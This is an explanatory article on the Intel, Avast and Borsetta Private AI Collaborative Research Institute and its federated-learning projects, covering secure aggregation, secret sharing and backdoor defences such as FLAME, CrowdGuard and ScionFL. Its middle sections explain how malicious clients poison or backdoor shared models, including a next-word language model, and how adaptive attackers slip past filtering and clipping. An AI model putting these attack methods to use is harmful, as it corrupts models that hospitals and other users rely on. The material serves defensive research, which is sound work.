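# The Private AI Collaborative Research Institute of Intel, Avast and Borsetta

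## What the institute was founded to do

The Private AI Collaborative Research Institute was a programme in which Intel, Avast and Borsetta paid university groups to work on machine learning that keeps data private and withstands tampering. Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, to fit examples. Companies usually gather these examples in one data centre first. The institute's researchers looked for ways to train and use models while the examples stay at the edge, meaning on the devices and local machines where data originates, such as phones, cars and hospital computers.

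The University Research & Collaboration Office of Intel, the American chipmaker, established the institute and then invited Avast and Borsetta to join, according to Intel's *Newly Launched Private AI Collaborative Research Institute Funds First 9 Research Projects*. Computer Weekly reported in *Avast and Borsetta to support Intel's AI security project* (2020) that the first proposal came earlier that year. The three companies called for research proposals in 2020, and on 3 December Avast (2020) announced in a press release that they had selected nine projects at eight universities.

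Each company gave a reason for taking part, though Intel's and Avast's would have suited almost any AI programme with little change. Richard Uhlig, the director of Intel Labs, expected AI to transform health care, cars, security and finance, and said that it would reach its potential only with research into "responsible, secure, and private AI". Michal Pechoucek, the chief technology officer of Avast, which sold antivirus and privacy software, called cooperation between industry and universities the key to the big questions about AI. He pointed to the laboratory Avast already ran at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Borsetta was a start-up that designed secure chips and computing services for the edge. Its chief executive, Pamela Norton, came close to describing its product when she said that the institute's mission matched the company's vision of data "provably protected" by edge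 services that people can trust.

*Private AI Collaborative Research Institute* (2020), by TU Darmstadt, one of the winning groups, describes the institute as "formed and funded by" the three companies. How much they paid is unknown. The press release, Intel's page and the universities' notices give no budget. The only indication of duration is in Avast's blog post *Private AI Research Institute*, which says the projects "will run for several years".

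The lack of funding figures is a little odd, because the sponsors published them for other projects. Intel and the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over five years, starting in 2021, for an institute on optimisation, and the Czech Technical University gives Avast's spending on the Prague laboratory as $1 million over five years. Intel's 2020 call for proposals for its programme on brain-inspired chips gives a hint of the possible scale. Projects in that programme ran for one or two years, and a typical grant supported one student or postdoctoral researcher, but it is unclear whether the nine awards were of that size.

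### Federated learning and its vocabulary

Most of the nine projects concern federated learning, in which data holders train a shared model without handing over their data. Reza Shokri, who later led one of the projects, and Vitaly Shmatikov described an early version of the idea in a 2015 paper. NUS's *A Decade of Impact* credits the paper with showing that several parties could train a model by exchanging only changes to it. Google researchers introduced the practical method from which the field grew in 2016, according to the Abu Dhabi research centre TII in *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI* (2025).

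The method works in rounds. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, meaning the changed parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round.

Take three hospitals and a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0.30. Hospital A has 100 patient records, hospital B has 300 and hospital C has 600. After local training A arrives at 0.80, B at 0.40 and C at 0.50. They send the server those three numbers and no records. The server averages them, giving each hospital weight in proportion to its records:

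(100 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.40 + 600 × 0.50) / 1,000 = (80 + 120 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.50

The next round starts from 0.50. A real model may have millions of parameters, and the server does this calculation for each one in every round.

Hospital A's value is twice hospital B's, perhaps because A treats children and B treats the elderly, so an average of 0.50 may work poorly for both. Researchers call data that differ between clients in this way heterogeneous, or "non-IID". A dishonest hospital A could also report 5.80 instead of 0.80, which would double the shared parameter to 1.00. Corrupting a shared model by contributing manipulated data or updates is called poisoning. A careful attacker would instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on certain inputs and work normally otherwise.

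Keeping the records local does not by itself guarantee privacy, because each update is computed from them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, treats the risk that one client could reconstruct another's private data from shared updates as an important open challenge.

The projects draw on four main defences:

- Secure aggregation combines updates so that the server learns the total but no single client's update. If the hospitals agree on random numbers that cancel out, say +70, −20 and −50, they can send 150, 100 and 250 in place of 80, 120 and 300, and the server still gets 500.
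- Secure multi-party computation is the wider family of cryptographic methods by which several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs.
- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, and engineers usually meet it by adding random noise.
- A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, built to keep its contents from the machine's owner and from other software. Intel's version is called SGX.

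### The case against central training

The sponsors set out five obstacles that the institute was to overcome. The first was that data sits in isolated silos, and hospital records are a convincing example. Intel wrote that privacy rules and regulation keep health data where it is, so nobody can pool it for training. Gruet describes the same barrier for patient scans in *From Cancer Research to Smart Cities*, an account of a later, publicly funded project at the University of Southern California. Federated learning has helped with this problem. Intel and Penn Medicine reported that it improved brain tumour detection by 33% in what Intel called the largest medical federated study to date.

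Home computers are a weaker example. Intel wrote that the data on personal computers and phones in billions of homes "cannot be uploaded due to privacy concerns", but Avast already collected threat data from more than 400 million devices, by the Czech Technical University's count. Threat data is much narrower than everything on a family's laptop. Uploading the rest is also feasible, but the law and the need for the owner's consent keep it at home.

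For autonomous cars, the difficulty is physical because they generate terabytes of traffic data, more than their connections can carry to a data centre. The sponsors added that central storage and computing are expensive. Sending model updates instead takes far less data. A model with ten million parameters, at four bytes each, produces a 40-megabyte update, so a car that took part in a hundred rounds would send 4 gigabytes, or 1/250 of a terabyte. Intel (2020) had made a similar argument in June, when it and the National Science Foundation funded research on wireless networks that included federated learning at the University of Southern California, another of the later winners. However, federated learning moves the computing to the devices. Intel acknowledges in its summary of the San Diego project that federated training, especially through secure protocols, takes so much computation that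 it is hard to put into practice.

The sponsors also argued that central models become outdated because companies collect data, train and deploy in infrequent batches, which they said makes continuous retraining "not possible". This is an overstatement, because a company whose devices send in data all day can retrain as often as its budget allows. The argument is stronger where the data cannot leave the device, but the obstacle there is the silo problem.

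The sponsors' argument is weakest on security. They wrote that anyone can attack central training by altering data between collection and the cloud, and that everyone has to trust a single data centre. But decentralised training, the alternative they preferred, does not obviously help. The operator of a data centre can inspect the examples and throw out suspicious ones. A federated server receives only updates, and under secure aggregation it receives only their total, so the operator could not pick out hospital A's false 5.80. The sponsors partly admitted this when they added that no framework existed for secure decentralised training among participants who may not trust one another. Several of the nine projects were meant to fill that gap.

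The last obstacle on the list was federated learning itself, which the sources describe differently. Intel wrote that federated learning "cannot reliably guarantee privacy and security". Avast wrote in the press release that it "cannot simultaneously guarantee accuracy, privacy, and security". UC San Diego's *Electrical engineer selected to lead Intel AI project* copied Intel's wording. Avast's blog kept the three goals from the press release but dropped "simultaneously".

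Intel's wording implies that the method has two defects, which engineers might repair one at a time, whereas the press release implies a trade-off, in which improving one property worsens another. The research of the time supports the trade-off. According to the 2019 survey, a model often becomes much less useful when each client adds its own noise for differential privacy. Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues (2020) likewise wrote in *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems* that noise lowers a model's quality, though usually by less when there is a lot of training data.

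The sponsors had a commercial interest in every point on the list, though that does not make the points false. Those about hospital records, bandwidth and the limits of federated learning are legal or technical, and people outside the three companies made them too. The points about stale models and insecure data centres owe more to what the sponsors sold, since both make the edge look better than the argument warrants. Borsetta's business was secure edge hardware. Avast wanted better malware detection, a stated goal of its Prague laboratory. Intel's interest was mixed, because it sold processors for data centres as well as for devices, and criticism of central computing was partly criticism of its own customers. But trusted execution environments suited Intel well. Using one always requires some trust in its provider, as Cammarota and colleagues acknowledged, and Intel is the provider of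 SGX, so a hospital that used SGX to avoid trusting a data centre would still have to trust Intel.

Intel was fairly open about such motives. *Intel Collaborative Research Institutes (ICRI)*, a page on the website of the earlier ICRI-CARS programme, lists scientific results and "business impact for Intel and its ecosystem partners" among the goals of Intel's university institutes.

### The nine awards

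Intel listed the winning projects with their principal investigators:

| University | Lead researcher | Project title |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Virginia Smith | Unified Framework for the Competing Constraints in Federated Learning |
| National University of Singapore | Reza Shokri | Robust and Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Transfer for Heterogeneous Decentralized Learning |
| Université Catholique de Louvain | Axel Legay, Thomas Given-Wilson | Federated Private Learning on Heterogeneous Devices |
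| University of California, San Diego | Farinaz Koushanfar | Private Decentralized Analytics on the Edge (PriDEdge) |
| University of Southern California | Salman Avestimehr, Murali Annavaram | Secure and Privacy Preserving Machine Learning: Foundations and Scalable System Design (PPML) |
| University of Toronto | Nicolas Papernot | Cryptography in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning |
| University of Waterloo | N. Asokan | Confidence in Distributed AI Systems |
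| Technical University of Darmstadt | Thomas Schneider | Engineering Private AI Systems (EPAI) |
| Technical University of Darmstadt, University of Würzburg | Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, Alexandra Dmitrienko | Decentralized Trustworthy Federated Learning (TRUFFLE) |

The table lists nine universities, although Intel and Avast both counted eight. The extra one is Würzburg. Avast left it off the list in the press release, and TU Darmstadt's *Successful due to expertise in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2020) presents TRUFFLE as Sadeghi's project alone. Intel named Würzburg and Dmitrienko in its description of TRUFFLE but kept the total at eight. Most likely, the sponsors counted the universities that led a project, with Darmstadt leading two and Würzburg joining as a partner. However, the University of Würzburg's *Intel launches Private AI Collaborative Research Institute* (2021) repeats the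 figure of eight and includes Würzburg among them.

### A network older than the launch

Several of the winners already knew the sponsors well, although Darmstadt described the selection as a worldwide competition. *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems*, which came out in August 2020, four months before the announcement, has 28 authors, including Rosario Cammarota, Matthias Schunter and Anand Rajan of Intel Labs, Schneider and Sadeghi of Darmstadt, Koushanfar of San Diego, and two people from Borsetta, one of them Norton. Norton, Borsetta's chief executive, had therefore already written a paper with the leaders of three of the nine winning projects.

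The paper by Cammarota and colleagues is about inference, the use of a finished model, rather than training. A customer wants an answer without revealing the question, and the company that owns the model wants to provide one without revealing the model. The paper reviews the available protections and finds none sufficient alone. A trusted execution environment is fast, but the data is unencrypted inside it. Multi-party computation hides the data and the model's parameters, but it takes a lot of computation, and the participants still learn how the model is built. The paper proposes combining techniques and lists what was missing, namely software to choose the right mix for a given task and set of machines, and new hardware to speed up the cryptography. Four months later, Schneider's project was to develop roughly that software, and Koushanfar's was to develop roughly that hardware.

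Other ties were older. Sadeghi and Asokan, who was then at Aalto University in Finland, had both worked in an Intel institute on secure computing that ran from 2012 to 2017, Aalto University reported when the institute's successor opened. The successor, which studied self-driving vehicles, drones and other autonomous systems, began in 2017 and was planned to run for five years, coordinated by Darmstadt, according to RUB's *More security for self-driving cars and drones*. Its website, ICRI-CARS, lists Schunter as the chief technologist of the Intel team at Darmstadt and Rajan as the institute's managing sponsor. Schneider's group called its award a continuation of work with Cammarota's team. Avast's known link is weaker. Avast (2019) announced Papernot as a speaker at its Prague conference in October 2019.

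Companies tend to fund people whose work they know, and these groups were strong. But the announcements don't include the number of proposals or the reasons for choosing among them, so an outsider cannot tell how open the competition was. Darmstadt was certainly prominent in the institute. Avast's announcement of its next conference in October 2021, *CyberSec&AI Connected 2021 will Address AI's Role in the Future*, named "the Technical University of Darmstadt's Private AI Collaborative Research Institute" as a co-organiser, as if the institute belonged to the university.

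The groups also wrote at least one paper together, "Vision: Challenges & Opportunities", which the University of Würzburg's *Private AI Collaborative Research Institute* page dates to 2021 and describes as the "Vision Paper of the Private AI Collaborative Research Institute". Its twenty authors include the leaders of every project except Schneider's, as well as Cammarota and Schunter from Intel, but not Norton or Pechoucek. No public copy has been found.

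## Projects on unreliable, malicious or differing participants

Four of the nine projects dealt with stopping some clients from corrupting the shared model and with training a model when honest clients hold very different data. These goals conflict because a rule that rejects unusual updates will reject both those from malicious clients and those from honest clients with unusual data, such as a children's hospital.

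TRUFFLE, which Sadeghi led in Darmstadt and Dmitrienko in Würzburg, has the most visible output. Intel summarised the plan as a framework that would resist poisoning, divide the server's work among several machines and use trusted execution environments. Two papers on backdoors, FLAME and CrowdGuard, credit the institute in their acknowledgements. FLAME's thirteen authors also include Schneider and Koushanfar, who led two of the other projects, so TRUFFLE may not be the only award that supported it. The University of Würzburg's project page lists two more papers from 2023, one on attackers who adapt to a defence and one on data that large training runs move to storage drives.

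### How FLAME works

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) treats each client's model as a vector with one entry per parameter. An attacker who trains on a lot of poisoned data gets a strong backdoor, but the model's vector points away from those of honest clients. An attacker who scales up an update to gain more influence on the average makes the vector too long. A careful attacker keeps the direction and length close to normal, which makes the model hard to spot but weakens the backdoor. FLAME has a step for each of these cases.

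The server first filters the models by measuring the angle between every pair, looking for one dense group that contains more than half of them, and dropping the rest. Earlier defences such as Auror sorted the models into two groups and dropped the smaller one. An attacker can beat that by having some clients send random models, which fill the smaller group while the poisoned models stay in the larger one with those from honest clients.

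Next comes clipping. The server measures how far each model has moved from the previous shared model, takes the median of those distances, and shortens any longer move to the median. Suppose hospital A sends its false 5.80 and the filter misses it. From a starting value of 0.30 the three hospitals have moved by 5.50, 0.10 and 0.20. The median is 0.20, so the server cuts A's move to 0.20 and counts its value as 0.50. FLAME gives all clients equal weight, because a dishonest one could lie about how many records it has, and the new shared value is

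(0.50 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.47

Without clipping it would be 2.23. A fixed limit works less well than the median because updates from honest participants shrink as training goes on. In one experiment, a fixed limit of 0.5 removed the backdoor but reduced normal accuracy to zero, while a limit of 10 let the backdoor through once attackers had poisoned 35% of their data.

Finally, the server adds random noise to every parameter of the combined model, to blur whatever trace of a backdoor is left. The typical size of the noise is

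σ = λ × S, where λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

S is the median distance from the clipping step. In differential privacy, ε limits how far a change in the training data can shift the probability of any outcome, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a model within such a limit cannot hold a backdoor, because it would be much the same with or without the poisoned data.

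That is reasonable when ε is around 1, which lets a probability change by a factor of about 2.7. But the experiments used values from 395 to 4,191. Even the lowest allows a factor of e³⁹⁵, a 172-digit number, which in practice is no limit. The proof also covers only linear models, not the neural networks that people actually train. The evidence for FLAME therefore comes from its experiments.

### What FLAME achieved in its own tests

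One experiment shows why the steps must be combined. It used network traffic from "internet of things" (IoT) devices, such as household cameras and smart plugs, and 40 of the 100 clients were attackers. Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level (σ = 0.10) that cut normal accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. With both filtering and clipping, the same smaller amount of noise removed the backdoor and left accuracy at 100%.

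Filtering alone is not enough, because an attacker can close the gap between poisoned and honest models that the filter relies on. Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 of 200 clients different shares of poisoned data, from 5% to 20%, so that their models filled this gap. With only the filter, the backdoor worked every time. By the paper's definitions, every model the filter rejected was honest, and two thirds of those it kept were poisoned. The full system filtered hardly any better, yet backdoor success fell to zero, because a poisoned model close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter carries a weak backdoor that a little noise erases.

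The main comparison used an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to a normal one during training and then scales it. The clients trained models for three tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts, sorting small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and telling normal IoT traffic from malware. Each cell gives backdoor success, then normal accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
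|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum (keeps the most typical model) | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold (penalises clients that are too alike) | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Auror (drops the smaller of two groups) | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| Adaptive averaging | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Noise, as in differential privacy | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
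| Median of each parameter | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

The Reddit accuracies are low because predicting the next word is hard, and even without an attack the model reached only 22.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.9% with FLAME, close to the 92.2% of an unattacked model, and 78.9% with the noise defence.

Of the defences compared, only FLAME stopped the backdoor on all three tasks without much loss of accuracy. Taking the median of each parameter also stopped it on all three, but greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two other defences matched FLAME on the kind of data that suited them, FoolsGold on the heterogeneous Reddit posts and adaptive averaging on the evenly distributed photographs. Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison using their own implementations of the rival defences.

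Other attacks on CIFAR-10 had slightly higher backdoor success rates, at 3.2% when attackers split the trigger among several clients and 4.0% when they targeted rare inputs. In the second case, normal accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

FLAME stops working once half the clients are malicious. Its filter keeps the majority group, so it discards the honest clients if the attackers are the majority, and the median is no longer safe either.

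FLAME also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server has to look at each client's model. The team built a version that two separate servers run using secure multi-party computation, but one round took about six hours for the Reddit model with 100 clients.

### CrowdGuard's inspection by the clients

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) deals with the same conflict by moving the inspection to the clients, because they have plenty of data on which to test a model and a server normally has none. The team presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2024.

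Each client sends its trained model to an enclave, a program inside a trusted execution environment, on the server. That enclave forwards the models to enclaves on the clients' machines, which test them on each client's own data. Before sending any model, the machines check one another's enclaves by attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code is running. Each client's data stays on its own machine, and nobody can read anyone else's model.

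The test cannot rely on the models' answers, because honest clients are unlikely to have examples containing the attacker's trigger. But planting a backdoor in a neural network also changes the outputs of some of its inner layers, even for ordinary inputs.

For each example, the enclave measures how far every layer's output has moved from that of the previous shared model. It divides this distance by the distance for the client's own model, which the client can assume to be clean. A ratio of 1 means that the two models have moved equally far. To make large differences stand out from small ones, the enclave subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, keeping the sign, so a ratio of 1.1 becomes 0.01 and a ratio of 3 becomes 4.

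The enclave condenses these figures into one number per model and compares the numbers above the median with those below it. If no model contains a backdoor, the two groups should look alike. If statistical tests find a difference, the enclave splits the models into two clusters, drops the smaller one and tests again, until the tests find no difference. Repeating this lets it remove several different backdoors one after another.

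Each client then sends the server a ballot that accepts or rejects every model. Attestation proves that the right code ran but not that the data was genuine, so a malicious client can produce a false ballot by feeding its enclave doctored examples. CrowdGuard's server groups similar ballots, discards the smaller group and adopts the most common ballot among the rest. Under a simple majority vote with nine attackers among twenty clients, a mistake by one honest client would leave ten votes against a poisoned model, one short of a majority. In a test where two honest clients each missed a poisoned model, majority voting caught 77.8% of the poisoned models and CrowdGuard's rule caught all of them.

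Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and rejected no benign one across dozens of settings on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The settings included clients with no classes in common and 49 attackers among 100 clients. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, normal accuracy was 62.0%, the same as without an attack, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to zero. These detection rates warrant some caution, because both datasets are small and old and nobody outside the team ran these tests.

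The exception was the first round, when training starts from a model with random parameters. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, including the poisoned ones, but according to the results table it rejected every model. Accepting the poisoned models did no harm in the experiment, because an untrained model changes so much in its first round that the backdoor did not take hold. From the second round on, CrowdGuard caught all the attackers.

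Checking twenty models took a client 29.5 seconds on average inside Intel's SGX, 18.1 seconds on the same processor without an enclave, and 12.8 seconds with a graphics processor (GPU). The GPU run had no enclave either, so it did not protect the other clients' models. Half a minute per round is little for a group of hospitals. With thousands of phones, sending every model to every client would be a much bigger problem. Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only some clients vote, but attackers could then make up a majority of the voters by chance.

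CrowdGuard also needs enclaves that nobody can break into. Rieger and colleagues set aside attacks on the enclaves, partly because known attacks would extract less than 100 bytes of a model per second, so a ten-megabyte model would take more than a day to copy. An encryption key, however, is only a few dozen bytes long. They acknowledge that someone who stole the right key could fake an enclave, and they point to published countermeasures.

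### The dispute over heterogeneous data

In the CrowdGuard paper, Rieger and colleagues argue that FLAME's noise harms the model and that its filter fails on heterogeneous data. They tested seven other defences in their experiments, but not FLAME. Rieger, Miettinen and Sadeghi also co-wrote the FLAME paper. The published detection rates cannot be compared directly, because CrowdGuard's is the share of poisoned models that it caught, while FLAME's is the share of rejected models that were poisoned.

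Nguyen and colleagues had tested FLAME on such data, dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs among clients in steps from a random mix to one class per client. At the uneven end of this range, the filter missed poisoned models, as the later criticism says. The backdoor success rate still stayed at zero because FLAME added more noise, and normal accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. On these figures, both complaints are correct but minor.

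FLAME did worse in later tests by other groups. In *FedBAP*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data with one client in ten malicious. The backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time in seven of nine combinations of attack, network and data. Newer attacks cannot fully explain this, because one of the attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 dates from 2017. A possible reason for the gap is that Nguyen and colleagues measured a round near the end of training, whereas Yan and colleagues averaged over the last 20 of 200 rounds, so remnants of the backdoor had time to build up.

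FLAME did better on evenly spread data. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), it cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 15%.

In two other evaluations of FLAME's filter, *Coward* (2025) found that it caught from 5% to 97% of attackers on CIFAR-100, depending on how the data were distributed, and *BackFed* (2025) found that it rejected 39% of honest updates on a set of handwritten characters. The rejected honest updates are a real drawback, but the missed attackers are weaker evidence against FLAME than they seem, because clipping and noise are meant to deal with attackers the filter misses.

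Most of these results come from researchers promoting a defence of their own, as Nguyen and colleagues were in 2021. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a mistaken attack paper that claimed to bypass FLAME, although its authors had built only the filtering step. They later corrected the paper. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still rates FLAME a strong candidate for highly heterogeneous data. But Yan and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured backdoor success directly, while the survey collects published results.

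In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Waterloo, another of the institute's universities, assume an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. Such an attacker defeated FLAME with a minority of the clients. They argue that filtering and clipping both work against updates that stand out, so many small, well-aimed ones can still get through. FLAME withstood the attack once they added a step in which the server briefly retrains the shared model on a small set of clean data. This requires the server to have clean data, which FLAME's designers had tried to avoid.

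No test of CrowdGuard from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Yan and colleagues describe it but did not include it in their experiments, so the original paper is still the only known source for its perfect scores. Backdoors remain a problem for the field. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested several defences for federated intrusion detection, and none of them reduced the success rate of backdoors with strong triggers below about 95%.

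### Carnegie Mellon, Singapore and Louvain

The other three projects were motivated more by differences between clients than by attacks. Smith's project at Carnegie Mellon addressed accuracy, fairness, robustness and privacy together, and treated heterogeneous data as a root cause of the conflict among them. For example, if the honest clients that FLAME's filter rejects include the only children's hospital, the shared model becomes harder to poison but worse for children. Noise added for privacy has a similar effect because it obscures the data of small groups first.

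Smith proposed to build on multi-task learning, in which each client has its own model and the models share what they have in common. Hospital A could then stay near its 0.80 while learning something from B and C, and a poisoned shared model would do less damage to a client that relies partly on its own model. Ditto, which Smith's group published in 2021, follows this approach, but its link to the institute is unconfirmed.

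Shokri's group in Singapore planned to have clients transfer knowledge instead of exchanging parameters. Exchanging parameters requires all clients to use the same kind of network, and according to Intel it also scales badly and creates many of the privacy and robustness problems. Clients usually transfer knowledge by sharing their models' predictions. For example, each hospital's model would label the same set of public scans, the server would average the labels, and each hospital would train its own model on the scans with the averaged labels, whatever type of network it used.

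Labels for 10,000 scans with ten possible diagnoses take up 0.4 megabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the ten-million-parameter update in the earlier example. Lying also becomes less effective, because a probability must be between 0 and 1, so nobody can report 5.80. Answers can still leak private data and attackers can still give wrong ones, so the group also wanted differential privacy and a proven limit on the harm malicious clients could do. No paper has been confirmed as coming from the project.

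The Louvain project was the closest to Avast's business. Legay and Given-Wilson wanted to detect and classify malware by combining observations from many different devices, such as phones, laptops and office servers. Each device may record only part of what a new malicious program does, and together they could give a fuller picture, provided that their owners' private data was not exposed. Malware is an especially difficult case for federated learning because the people who write it have a strong incentive to join as clients and poison the model by training it to ignore their programs. Intel's summary of the project mentions privacy but not poisoning.

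No results from the Louvain project have been confirmed either. The 2021 joint vision paper is the only known publication that connects these three projects with the institute.

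## Projects on keeping data and models secret

The other five projects dealt with confidentiality. They were needed because a server can sometimes recover a hospital's records by reversing the calculation that produced the hospital's update.

A very small model might predict a patient's risk by multiplying age and heart rate by one weight each and adding a constant. In the usual training method, a single record changes the constant by a small amount that depends on the prediction error, and changes each weight by that amount times the patient's age or heart rate. If the constant changes by 0.001, the age weight by 0.070 and the heart-rate weight by 0.080, the server can calculate the patient's age (70) and heart rate (80) by dividing each weight's change by the constant's change.

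An update from thousands of records mixes them together, so simple division no longer works, but an attacker can still search for invented records that would have produced the same update. A dishonest server can do more, because it chooses which clients take part and which model they receive. It can send out a model designed to make the updates more revealing. CleverHans Lab's *Publications*, a list from Papernot's group in Toronto, includes a 2021 paper by Boenisch and colleagues subtitled "Federated Learning Is Not Private".

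### Secret sharing

One way to achieve secure aggregation is secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and two servers need to compute only the sum. The clients and servers keep only the last two digits of any result, so 104 counts as 4. Each client sends a random number to server 1 and sends server 2 the number that, added to the random one, gives the client's secret number.

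| | Secret | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Client 2 | 7 | 88 | 19 |
| Client 3 | 2 | 35 | 67 |
| Sum | 13 | 84 | 29 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the total. The two totals add up to 113, which counts as 13. Server 1 has received only random numbers, and server 2's numbers look just as random without the other column.

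If the servers compare columns, however, they can read every secret. Clients 1 and 2 could also subtract their numbers from the sum, 13, and learn that client 3 holds a 2.

### ScionFL and compressed updates

Schneider's project in Darmstadt, EPAI, was meant to combine cryptography with protected hardware and, according to Intel, allow the most efficient mix to be selected automatically for each use. Its main confirmed result uses only cryptography. *ScionFL* (Ben-Itzhak, Möllering and colleagues, 2022) credits the institute and describes it as funded by Intel, Avast and VMware.

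ScionFL is meant for phones and other devices with slow uploads. Engineers often compress the updates from such devices, in the extreme case to one bit per parameter instead of 32. The client sends the smallest and largest values in its update, plus a 0 or a 1 for each parameter to show which of the two replaces it. The client chooses at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. If the two values are 0.2 and 0.6, a parameter of 0.3 becomes 0.6 a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise. Each client's update is very rough, but the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of clients.

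Earlier secure aggregation schemes typically turned every compressed parameter back into a 32-bit number, which lost the reduction in data from compression. ScionFL's clients split the compressed bits directly into random pieces for the servers. They generate most of these pieces from a seed agreed with the servers in advance, so each client sends data to only one server. For LeNet, a small image network with 61,706 parameters, the upload is about 9 kilobytes, compared with 247 kilobytes uncompressed.

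This makes the servers' job harder. Servers can add shared numbers without communicating, as in the table, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Because every client has its own smallest and largest values, the servers must multiply each secret bit by that client's secret range before they can add. With 500 clients and LeNet, that means about 30 million multiplications per round.

Ben-Itzhak and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first, taken from earlier work by Beguier and colleagues, is to average the bits and the ranges separately and multiply the two averages. The servers then need only one multiplication per parameter, however many clients there are, but the result is approximate. For two clients with bits 1 and 0 and ranges 0.4 and 0.6, the shortcut gives 0.25 instead of the correct average, 0.20.

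The second shortcut concerns the form in which the servers hold each bit. With three servers, a secret bit b consists of three random bits, and b is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. To do arithmetic with b, the servers have to convert it:

b = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃

ScionFL replaces the middle term with its average value, −1.5, which avoids some of the multiplications. For a secret 1, the formula then gives 5.5 if all three pieces are 1 and −0.5 in the other three cases. Both answers are far from 1, but the average over the four cases is exactly 1.

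When LeNet was trained on the MNIST handwritten digits with 500 clients per round, traffic between the servers fell from 16.14 to 0.94 gigabytes per round. Accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 98.71%, compared with 99.04% for unprotected training.

ScionFL did less well with a bigger network, ResNet9, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With 40 clients per round, accuracy was 3.14 percentage points lower than without protection. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues expect this gap to disappear with thousands of clients, but their computer did not have enough memory to test that. Traffic between the servers fell from about 101 to 8 gigabytes per round, but that still adds up to 64 terabytes over the experiment's 8,000 rounds. The servers can exchange all but about 46 megabytes per round before the updates arrive.

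The team simulated ScionFL's server protocol to see how it affects accuracy but did not measure its run time, so ScionFL's speed is unknown.

### ScionFL's defence and its limit

ScionFL also includes a defence against clients who try to make the model worse in general, rather than plant a backdoor. The servers calculate the length of each update and shorten any that is more than three times the average. They then compare the direction of each update with the average update and drop those that differ most. A compressed update contains only two different values, so the servers can easily calculate its length by counting the ones and zeros. Each client also submits its own figure for the length, which the servers check by squaring it, because square roots of secret values take a lot of computation.

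In the main test, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. The attack reduced ResNet9's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 20% without the defence, and by at most 7.7% or 10.7% with it, depending on the type of compression.

The attack in this test keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, and the defence looks weaker against an attacker who sends much larger updates. Suppose nine honest updates have length 1 and a malicious one has length 100. The average length is 10.9, so the servers shorten the malicious update only to 32.7, three times the average. The malicious update also largely determines the average direction, so the servers may drop honest updates and keep the malicious one. FLAME uses the median length instead of the average, which would cut the malicious update to 1.

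Data stays private even if attackers control all the servers but one, as long as the servers follow the protocol and only try to learn more than they should. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues say they could extend this privacy guarantee to servers that cheat, but they leave guaranteeing correct results in that case to future work. In the example above, server 2 could announce 30 instead of 29, and everyone would accept 14 as the sum.

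### San Diego's chips and proofs

Koushanfar's project, PriDEdge, set out to make cryptography faster by building it into hardware. According to UC San Diego, the new circuits would speed up three methods. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Yao's garbled circuits, one party encrypts every step of a calculation and another carries it out without seeing the values. Shamir's secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them recover it and any fewer reveal nothing. For example, the secret 5 can be the height of the line 5 + 3x at x = 0. The pieces are then the heights 8, 11 and 14 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one does not.

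The plan was to put several of these accelerators on one chip, where they could share resources and work alongside Intel's processors. No paper on such a chip has been confirmed as the institute's work.

The project's likely result is a piece of software. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges "the Intel Collaborative Research Institute" but omits the words "Private AI". Intel had other institutes with similar names, so the paper's link to this one is probable but not certain.

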